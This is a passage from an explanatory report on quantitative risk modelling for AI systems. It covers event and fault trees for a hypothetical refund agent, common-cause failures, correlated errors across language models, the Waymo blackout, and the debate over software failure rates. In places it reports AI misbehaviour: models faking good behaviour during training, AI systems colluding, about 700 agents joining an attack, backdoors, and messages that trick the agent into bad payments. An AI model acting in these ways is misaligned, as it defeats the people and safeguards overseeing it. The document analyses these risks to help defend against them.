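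If one optimistic analyst had set all four numbers a factor of three too low, the errors would not cancel, and the true figure would be 81 times the estimate, or about 590 a year. SaferAI's program therefore draws all the values in a run from the same expert, so that a run can reflect one person's optimism about every step.

Jackson and colleagues have proposed a different network, intended to show when AI-assisted cyberattacks cross a limit that should trigger a pause or an audit. It includes defenders' measures as variables. But the arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. It can also require many estimates, since a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities.

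### What the cyberattack models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated more damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors was the main cause in every case. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's stated reason was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, though, probably comes from the way the method handles ranges. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the researchers calculate the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

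average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With values of 10, 20 and 90, the average is 30. If the language model keeps the most likely value at 20 but narrows the range by lowering the highest value to 30, the average drops to 20, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attempts. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's ranges in these scenarios were often much narrower than those estimated without AI.

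A comparison of human and simulated experts was possible only for the attack on a smaller business. The language model's probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6 per cent on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the language model's. The estimates for the other eight scenarios come from the language model alone, so they may also be too low.

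The human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Objections from the workshop

Jackson and colleagues discussed such models with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these models.

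The old objection to WASH-1400, that no list of scenarios is complete, applies here too, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. The refund agent's event tree gave seven harmful payments a year, and one overlooked route added twelve more. A lower bound can support a decision to act, since seven a year may already be too many, but it can't support a claim that the system is safe enough. An estimate may not even be a lower bound if the figures for the listed paths are wrong. If the clerk actually misses one bad payment in 50, the estimate for the refund agent's listed paths falls from seven a year to less than one.

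The probability estimates are disputed. Benchmarks indicate that a capability exists but not how often someone will use it to do harm, and incident reports are incomplete and seldom record AI's role. Few experts know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. Language models are cheaper than experts, but using them to estimate the danger of language models is circular, and a more capable model might have an incentive to distort its answers. Several participants doubted that more detailed risk models would help while the data are this poor, because extra detail can make guesses look precise. Most risk models describe attackers and defenders at one moment, though both change their methods from month to month.

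These disputes would matter less if anyone could check the models' results. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can run a controlled trial of how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step.

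The retailer can do something similar by slipping 200 fake bad payments into the clerk's queue. If the clerk approves about 40, the estimate of 1 in 5 is reasonable, at least for payments like the fake ones. The retailer has no comparable test for how often a faulty update will remove the cap, and it is debatable whether software has a failure rate at all.

### What rough estimates can settle

Defenders of these methods reply that decisions often need only a ranking. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still show the same countermeasure reducing it most. They suggest running several models with different assumptions and trusting the conclusions that hold in all of them. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also argue that an estimate accurate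 to within a factor of ten, with its reasons written down, is a better basis for a decision than calling a catastrophe "plausible".

This reply holds for some rankings but not for others. Halving the clerk's misses halves the harm from bad proposals, whatever the other three numbers are, and making the cap ten times more reliable cuts that harm by nine-tenths. An analyst can therefore compare measures along one route without knowing how often the route leads to harm. Comparing two routes is harder. The sofa appears to cause more harm than the missing cap, at twelve payments a year against seven, but the seven could be anything from one to 66, so the missing cap might cause more. A regulator with a limit of ten harmful payments a year also could not use that range to decide whether the agent passes.

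Writing out the numbers also exposes the assumptions behind them. Murray and colleagues publish theirs partly so that other experts can identify the exact figure they dispute, which is difficult when a report says only that AI "significantly" increases a risk. In the refund agent's fault tree, the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the cap assumes two outages in ten years: one of 53 hours before anyone notices that an update has removed the cap, and one of 35 hours before anyone notices that someone has typed the wrong limit. The retailer could have a program send the cap a fake payment of 5,000 dollars every hour and raise an alarm if it goes through. If staff then stopped all payments immediately, the two outages would last at most two hours in total instead of 88. That would cut the harm from bad proposals at least 44-fold, even if there are far more or fewer of them than the estimated seven a year.

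## When failures are not independent

The estimate of seven harmful payments a year came from multiplying the failure rates of the refund agent's safeguards. Multiplying them is correct only if the failure of one safeguard leaves the others as reliable as before. But safeguards often share a power supply, a settings file or a programmer's misunderstanding, so one cause can make several of them fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the AEC blamed it for much of the error in its contractor's reactor estimates of the 1960s.

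### The beta-factor model

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails with probability Q when the plant needs it, and a share β of those failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a flood. The plant loses both pumps if a shared cause strikes or if each pump fails for its own reasons:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

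If Q is 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared, this gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.0001, so the plant loses both pumps about 11 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Adding a third pump hardly helps, because a flood that stops two pumps probably stops three. The chance of losing them all stays at about 0.001, whereas it would fall to one in a million if the pumps failed independently. Halving β, for instance by putting the pumps in separate rooms, reduces the chance of losing both pumps in a two-pump system to about 0.0006.

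Engineers estimate β from records of similar equipment, and AI developers have few such records. The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. That assumption fits a flood that stops every pump in a room, but a confusing message may only make two AI models more likely to err.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied this subtler kind of dependence in N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a voting routine accepts the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

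The teams' programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. For a given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probabilities are:

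P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies across inputs. The variance is never negative, so programs drawn from the same pool fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and 1 per cent have a difficulty of 0.5. One program then fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. If the failures of two programs were independent, both would fail with probability 0.006², or about 0.000036. But both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times as high. Almost all the joint failures happen on the hard inputs.

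Voting does even worse in this example. A majority vote of three programs fails with probability 0.005, compared with 0.006 for one program, because on an input that defeats half of all programs, a majority of three is also wrong half the time. If failures were independent, the vote would fail 56 times less often than one program.

### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that a common set would not filter out shared faults.

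The researchers then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in only about 127. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

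Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees, but not both. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first failed too. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

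Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which testers found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

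Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also said the UCLA group had not tested for independence. They cited a NASA-led replication, which included one of their critics, John Kelly. It tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is only one side's account, but the replication is strong support. Another critic, Michael Lyu, later wrote with Cai and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that fault correlation was still "a debatable topic".

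Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for their own programs, a narrower claim than many people remember, and said explicitly that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Their data support this. On average, a single program failed in 0.07 per cent of cases, and three programs with a majority vote failed in 0.004 per cent, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

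The main practical objection to the method used to be that writing five programs costs about five times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models write code so cheaply. But if the same model writes all five versions, they may well share more hard inputs than programs written by 27 different students.

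### Language models that make the same mistakes

A developer who uses one language model to check another relies on them to make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a typical pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Agreement was about two percentage points higher when one company had made both models, so using another company's model as the checker removes little of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong.

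The same data give a rough estimate of how often two models miss the same question. On questions that at least one of them missed, the two gave the same wrong answer about 24 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, so both were wrong on about 40 per cent (0.24 / 0.60) of the questions that at least one missed. If the two models are equally accurate, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 57 per cent of the time. However, choosing an answer is a different task from checking one, and a reviewer may detect a mistake that it would have made itself.

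Large groups of models share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. If each model had independently been wrong half the time, all 37 would have failed on about one question in 137 billion. Sometimes all the models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers. Errors in the answer key may explain some of these shared failures, since they would make good models look wrong together, but they can't easily explain the questions on which the models chose different wrong answers.

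Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right only 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right 95 per cent of the time. The comparison with the best single model slightly favours that model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

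This diversity has a different effect under a veto than under a vote. If any of the 15 models can block a payment, one correct objection is enough to stop it, even if the other 14 approve. But a false alarm from any one model also blocks an honest customer's payment.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also combine alignment techniques, which are meant to make the models themselves behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much the risk of every technique failing depends on whether the failures are independent. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always occur together.

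They considered seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses ratings by another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
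- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but would not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results.

For each one they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail. The table gives the verdicts in their summary.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
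| Developers won't accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
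| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| A model carries over the wrong lesson from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest techniques to add to today's models, but five of the seven failure conditions apply to all three. A developer who combines them therefore gets much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since only the last condition, high cost, clearly defeats both. But cost differs from the other conditions, because a developer who finds debate too expensive won't use it at all, however cheap representation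 engineering is.

Dung and Mai based these verdicts on argument and published studies, and they call their analysis exploratory. They didn't measure how often any technique fails, so the table doesn't give a β or a joint probability. Two techniques that share five conditions may still fail at different times if one withstands much more deception than the other. The verdicts are also inconsistent on iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai describe in the text as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion but list in their summary as vulnerable to neither. They also left out monitoring and other outside controls, which a developer would want to combine with training because they work differently from it.

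### A power cut in San Francisco

An outside event can also affect many copies of a system at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

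KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told a city hearing it had about 70 remote workers serving some 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each request takes a minute, so the workers can answer 70 a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, 25 requests arrive a minute and nobody waits long. But if a blackout makes 800 cars ask once every ten minutes, those cars alone send 80 requests a minute, and the queue keeps growing. An analyst who measured waiting times on ordinary days would have found almost no delay.

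City officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some reports describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure probably counts stops, since Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800. The power cut also disrupted the backup arrangements. Cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, as CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports, and an emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

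Waymo has since updated its cars to account for regional outages and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. The update should reduce requests in the next power cut, but an earthquake could still cause the same queue of requests. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

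Copies of an AI system can also influence each other. OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 AI agents from one another, but about 700 of them joined a single attack in July 2026, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra helped write METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The refund agent again

The refund agent's safeguards could easily depend on each other in two ways. Suppose the retailer measured the second model's miss rate of 1 in 10 on bad payments that its staff had invented. In use, the second model checks the agent's own mistakes. If both are built on similar language models, a message that misled the agent may well mislead the second model too. Suppose it misses 6 in 10 of the agent's mistakes.

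Suppose also that the rule sending payments above 200 dollars to the clerk sits in the same software as the cap. Half of the cap's failures disable that rule too, so the clerk never sees the payment. In the other half, the clerk still misses 1 in 5. Once the cap has failed, the chance that the clerk doesn't stop a bad payment is therefore:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The agent still makes 365,000 bad proposals a year, and the cap still fails in 1 in 1,000 cases. The new yearly figure is:

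365,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 131

That is 18 times the estimate that assumes independent failures, although neither the agent nor the cap has become less reliable. A faulty update that removed both the cap and the clerk's rule for 53 hours would let through about 1,300 wrongful payments.

Dependence also changes the ranking. With independent safeguards, the repeated sofa refunds caused more harm than bad proposals, at twelve payments a year against seven. Once dependence is included, bad proposals cause about eleven times as much harm as the sofa refunds. An analyst who trusts a ranking because the exact numbers don't matter must therefore also check that it holds under plausible kinds of dependence.

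The table shows what each remedy would achieve.

| Change | Harmful payments a year from bad proposals |
|---|---|
| None | 131 |
| Put the clerk's rule in separate software | 44 |
| Find a reviewer that misses only 1 in 10 of the agent's mistakes | 22 |
| Make both changes | 7 |
| Test the cap every hour and stop payments if it is missing | 3 |

The hourly test works best because it shortens the time without a cap, which helps no matter how strongly the reviewer and the clerk depend on each other. But the test must not run on the software it checks, or the same faulty update could disable the test.

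### Diversity, separation and measurement

Separation removes shared causes that engineers can name, such as one settings file or one room. Diversity means using safeguards that work in different ways, which also helps against causes that nobody has named. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool. For two different kinds of safeguard, A and B, the corresponding formula is:

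P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If A and B in the earlier example each found 1 per cent of inputs hard, but different ones, they would fail together with probability 0.000011, less than a third of the 0.000036 expected if their failures were independent. The refund agent's cap comes closest to failing on different inputs from the others, because a persuasive message that misleads both AI models does not affect a comparison between two numbers.

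Writing safeguards separately and hoping that they differ is less effective than deliberately removing common causes of failure. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for these causes and change their designs to remove them, and suggest that software engineers need comparable methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that testing can reduce diversity while it improves reliability. If a retailer uses the same thousand test payments to correct two reviewers, each will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the tests could not reveal, and both reviewers may share them.

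To measure dependence, a tester needs to run the safeguards on the same inputs and count how often they fail together, because separate miss rates don't show this. The retailer can save the bad proposals that the cap refuses, about 1,000 a day, and use them as inputs. It could show 1,000 of them to the second model in a copy of the system and slip the same ones into the clerk's queue, 50 a day for 20 days. The clerk must see the payments that the second model blocks as well as those it passes.

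Suppose the second model passes 600 of 1,000 proposed payments and the clerk passes 200. If their errors were independent, about 120 payments would pass both checks. If 180 pass both, the clerk misses 30 per cent of the payments that get past the second model, and the analyst should use that figure in the event tree instead of 20 per cent. The proposed payments are all above the cap, so the result may not hold for smaller ones.

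This experiment would not reveal the faulty update, because the clerk's rule works normally during it. To find the connection, the retailer can disable the cap in a copy of the whole payment system, submit a payment of 5,000 dollars, and check whether the payment still appears in the clerk's queue.

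## Whether software can have a failure rate

The estimate that the refund agent's cap fails 1 time in 1,000 is based on mistakes in setting and updating the cap, so it measures the reliability of the retailer's staff at least as much as that of the cap. It is less clear whether the cap's program would have a failure rate if nobody ever changed it. Engineers have argued about this since the 1970s.

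### The case against

Hardware engineers find failure rates by counting failures. If a manufacturer runs 10,000 relays for 1,000 hours each and five fail, the rate is five failures in ten million hours. This rate is a fair guide to the next relay because the same factory made it and it is exposed to the same kinds of damage. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* links these random failures to the flat part of the "bathtub curve", the period after early manufacturing defects have appeared and before parts wear out.

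Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that none of this carries over to software. A program fails because of a flaw in its design, which every copy contains from the first day. Engineers call such a failure systematic, because it recurs whenever its trigger does. Programs don't fail from corrosion, fatigue or fungus, and their copies don't vary as manufactured parts do.

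Identical copies of a program fail on the same inputs. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two navigation computers running the same program. The rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight because its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the program to store. The backup computer shut down less than a tenth of a second before the main one, whereas two relays would be very unlikely to fail so close together by chance.

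A program fails every time something triggers a flaw in it, and never fails if it has no flaws. When mechanical engineers ask for a program's reliability, Daniels and Tudor are inclined to answer either 1 or 0. A failure rate per hour seems to describe nothing in the program, because the program does not change as time passes.

### The flaw is fixed but its trigger is uncertain

Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering in London, accepts nearly all of this but not the conclusion. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tockey (2015) quotes his reply from a 2015 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. Littlewood agrees that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur. But nobody knows when the outside world will next produce them, so failures are unpredictable and engineers need probability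 to describe them. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* adds that the same measures of reliability suit both systematic and random faults, although the mathematical models usually differ in detail.

On this view, a failure rate belongs to a program together with its operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that it meets in real use. For a program that handles one input at a time:

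P(failure) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of inputs that are x, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers all possible inputs. Daniels and Tudor describe f, which is fixed, while Littlewood's uncertainty comes from p.

Tudor had also made his objection in the 2015 discussion, where he accepted that the environment is random but insisted that the software is not, and so has no reliability. Another message in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015) suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". This removes much of the disagreement about words, but not the practical problem of whether anyone knows the environment well enough to calculate the sum.

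### A program with one faulty input

Tockey gives an example of a program that reads a whole number and adds one. It works for every number except the largest that the computer can store, where the addition overflows. On a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, that number is 2,147,483,647, one of about 4.3 billion possible values.

| Inputs | When the program fails |
|---|---|
| Random numbers, all equally likely | Once in about 50 days on average |
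| The number of items in a customer's order | Never |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | For certain, after just under 25 days |
| Numbers chosen by someone who knows the flaw | Whenever that person likes |

The program is the same in every row, so Daniels and Tudor are right that the failure rate isn't a property of the program. But when the inputs are random numbers, "once in 50 days" is as useful to an operator as the failure rate of a relay. An average rate is misleading if the inputs count upwards, because after 24 days a tester would have seen two billion successes and no failures, and would be most confident just before the program failed.

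Daniels and Tudor use similar examples. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail the next time. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that both examples break the rules of the method. A Bernoulli process is a series of trials in which the chance of failure is constant and earlier trials don't affect later ones. The tester must define a trial, including its starting state and what counts as success. Ladkin describes a simplified device for emergency reactor shutdown that resets all its memory to zero after each command, so its trials can meet these conditions. A counter that keeps its value from one trial to the next cannot meet them. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical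 Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, likewise call it a "textbook mistake" to test date-dependent software without a proper sample of the dates on which people will use it.

The answer is statistically correct, but it helps only a tester who already knows that the program contains a counter or depends on the date. Daniels and Tudor's better argument is that such dependencies are very hard to find. Ariane 5's navigation program had worked on Ariane 4, which flew a different path and never produced such a large number. Running more copies doesn't help either. A million copies that each run for an hour add up to a million hours, but if the flaw takes two hours to appear, none of them will show it.

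The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor concede that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. Littlewood and Strigini say it doesn't suit every system, but they defend it for reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and engineers know the conditions well. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the main software-based protection system was allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this limit.

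### How standards avoid the question

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, each with a numerical target. A safety function that acts only occasionally may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands at level 1, and between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 at level 4. But developers mainly show that the function's software complies by following recommended methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing it, and these recommendations become stricter at higher levels. The standard also recommends statistical testing, and an optional annex explains how to infer a failure rate from a record without failures, but a level 3 label on software doesn't mean that anyone has measured how often it fails.

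The aviation standard DO-178C sets no numerical failure rates for software. Developers instead assign software a level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be, and software at a higher level must meet more objectives and undergo more independent checks. RTCA, which publishes the standard, warns that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from measurements of the development process because it had no confidence in the available methods.

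Littlewood cites a version of this passage with the added words "at the level required for this purpose". He suspects this wording could mean that engineers can measure a rate but know it would fall far short of the one failure in a billion hours that aviation demands. Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by testing before an aircraft enters service.

Daniels and Tudor cite the safety record instead. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and they knew of none destroyed in passenger service because software developed to this standard had failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive, but reply that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument. To complete that argument, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems had reached the target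 and that following the standard was the reason. Littlewood and Strigini would use evidence of careful development as a rough starting estimate, then refine it using results from testing and operation.

The record also depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight-control program pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed. According to Daniels and Tudor, the program met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. If only departures from requirements counted as failures, neither crash would include a software failure. The refund agent's repeated payments for one sofa would be missing from its failure rate for the same reason.

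### Software in nuclear risk assessments

An analyst who draws a fault tree for a reactor has to assign the software a probability of failure, and leaving the software out amounts to assigning zero. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a National Research Council report advising the US nuclear regulator, calls it impractical to give up probabilistic analysis. The analyst could instead assume that the software never fails, assume that it always fails and design the plant to survive, or estimate a probability from data and random tests.

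For the refund agent, the expected number of large wrongful payments depends heavily on how often the analyst assumes the cap fails. The agent makes 365,000 bad proposals a year, and when the cap fails, 36 per cent of them get past both the second model and the clerk. Bad proposals therefore cause no large wrongful payments if the cap never fails, about 131 a year if it fails once in 1,000 times, and about 131,000 a year if it always fails. Assuming constant failure shows how much the design depends on the cap, but it doesn't help estimate the likely losses.

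The committee acknowledged the controversy over whether software fails randomly. But it agreed that analysts could use a failure probability to judge how much a digital system contributes to the whole plant's risk, and that this was better than ignoring software. It recommended using good development practice, random testing and expert judgement together to set bounds on the probability, then checking whether the conclusions depend too heavily on uncertain figures. For example, if the cap's failure probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, bad proposals cause between 13 and 1,314 wrongful payments a year. Even 13 is slightly more than the 12 caused by the sofa problem, so the retailer can rank the two without knowing the exact rate.

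Nancy Leveson, a member of the committee, did not accept its conclusion that software probabilities are much like the probabilities of other rare events. The committee recorded her dissent in a footnote without giving her reasons.

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that the reliability of digital systems is still hard to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and engineers don't classify failures consistently. In June 2026, the US regulator published a longer study, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026).

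### Why trained models are harder

Developers of conventional software who cannot give a failure rate can at least show that they followed a rigorous process. Each stage of development is meant to remove faults left by earlier ones, and engineers can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. This works much less well for a trained model because its behaviour comes from data. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find abnormalities in X-rays that instead learns to read the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. The developers could have followed a strict process and still trained that model. Adelard therefore expects compliance with development standards to bring limited benefits for most trained models.

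Instead of statistics, Daniels and Tudor prefer mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They report a 2018 trial in which three methods each found all 48 errors planted in automotive software. A proof-based tool from Tudor's own company also found a 49th, and in one case took 10 hours instead of 52. But such a tool needs a precise specification, which a trained model's task often lacks, so the case for proof is also much weaker for trained models.

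Developers have less to gain from rigour and proof, so they depend more on counting failures. Adelard notes that a trained model's failures are systematic in principle, but that nobody can describe in advance which inputs will cause them, so in practice it makes more sense to treat them as random. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that measuring random failures will not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. This is a good reason not to rely on a failure rate alone. If the refund agent pays out on 30 per cent of runs with a forged receipt, the retailer can't tell why from that figure, but can still use it to decide whether to let the agent handle receipts at all.

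Adelard assumes that an AI component always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that picks words partly at random doesn't, unless the random numbers count as part of the input. If they don't, f(x) can lie between 0 and 1, and for the forged receipt it is 0.3. The objection that software always repeats its failures then no longer applies, but the tester must decide carefully what counts as one trial. If ten attempts with the receipt are independent, a customer who makes all ten has a 97 per cent chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the agent keeps notes on customers between conversations, a lie told on Monday can influence a payment on Tuesday, just as Ladkin's counter carries its value from one trial to the next.

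### When the inputs and the model change

An AI system can fail more often once people learn what makes it fail, whereas lightning strikes a relay no more often when people know that lightning breaks it. Suppose a certain message tricks the refund agent half the time, and ten customers a day happen to send something like it. The agent then makes five bad proposals a day. If someone posts the message online and 10,000 people a day copy it, the agent makes 5,000, although the model hasn't changed.

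Hidden triggers make past success even less informative. Daniels and Tudor mention a secret flight simulator in Microsoft Excel 97 that opened after a precise series of keystrokes and clicks. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but anyone with the instructions could open it every time. Adelard warns that a third-party model may contain a backdoor, deliberate or accidental, that makes it misbehave under specific circumstances.

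The inputs can also change without any attacker. Suppose the agent overpays on one in 100,000 ordinary requests but one in 1,000 requests to return a gift without a receipt. If these returns make up 1 per cent of its million daily requests, it overpays about 20 times a day. If their share rises to 20 per cent in January, it overpays 208 times a day. A retailer that has measured the two kinds of request separately can predict this increase by changing their weights in the sum. It can't predict the effect of a kind of request it has never seen.

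Updates are a different problem because they replace the system that the retailer tested. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to a program restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the old results. For ordinary software, engineers can often justify this by tracing which parts a change affects. Adelard considers such tracing infeasible for all but the simplest trained models. Retraining a model to correct one mistake can alter its answers to every other input, and even the order of the training data can matter, so a change to the training process will probably require testing the whole model again. If a full test takes six weeks and a new version arrives every month, the retailer never has a finished result for the version it is using.

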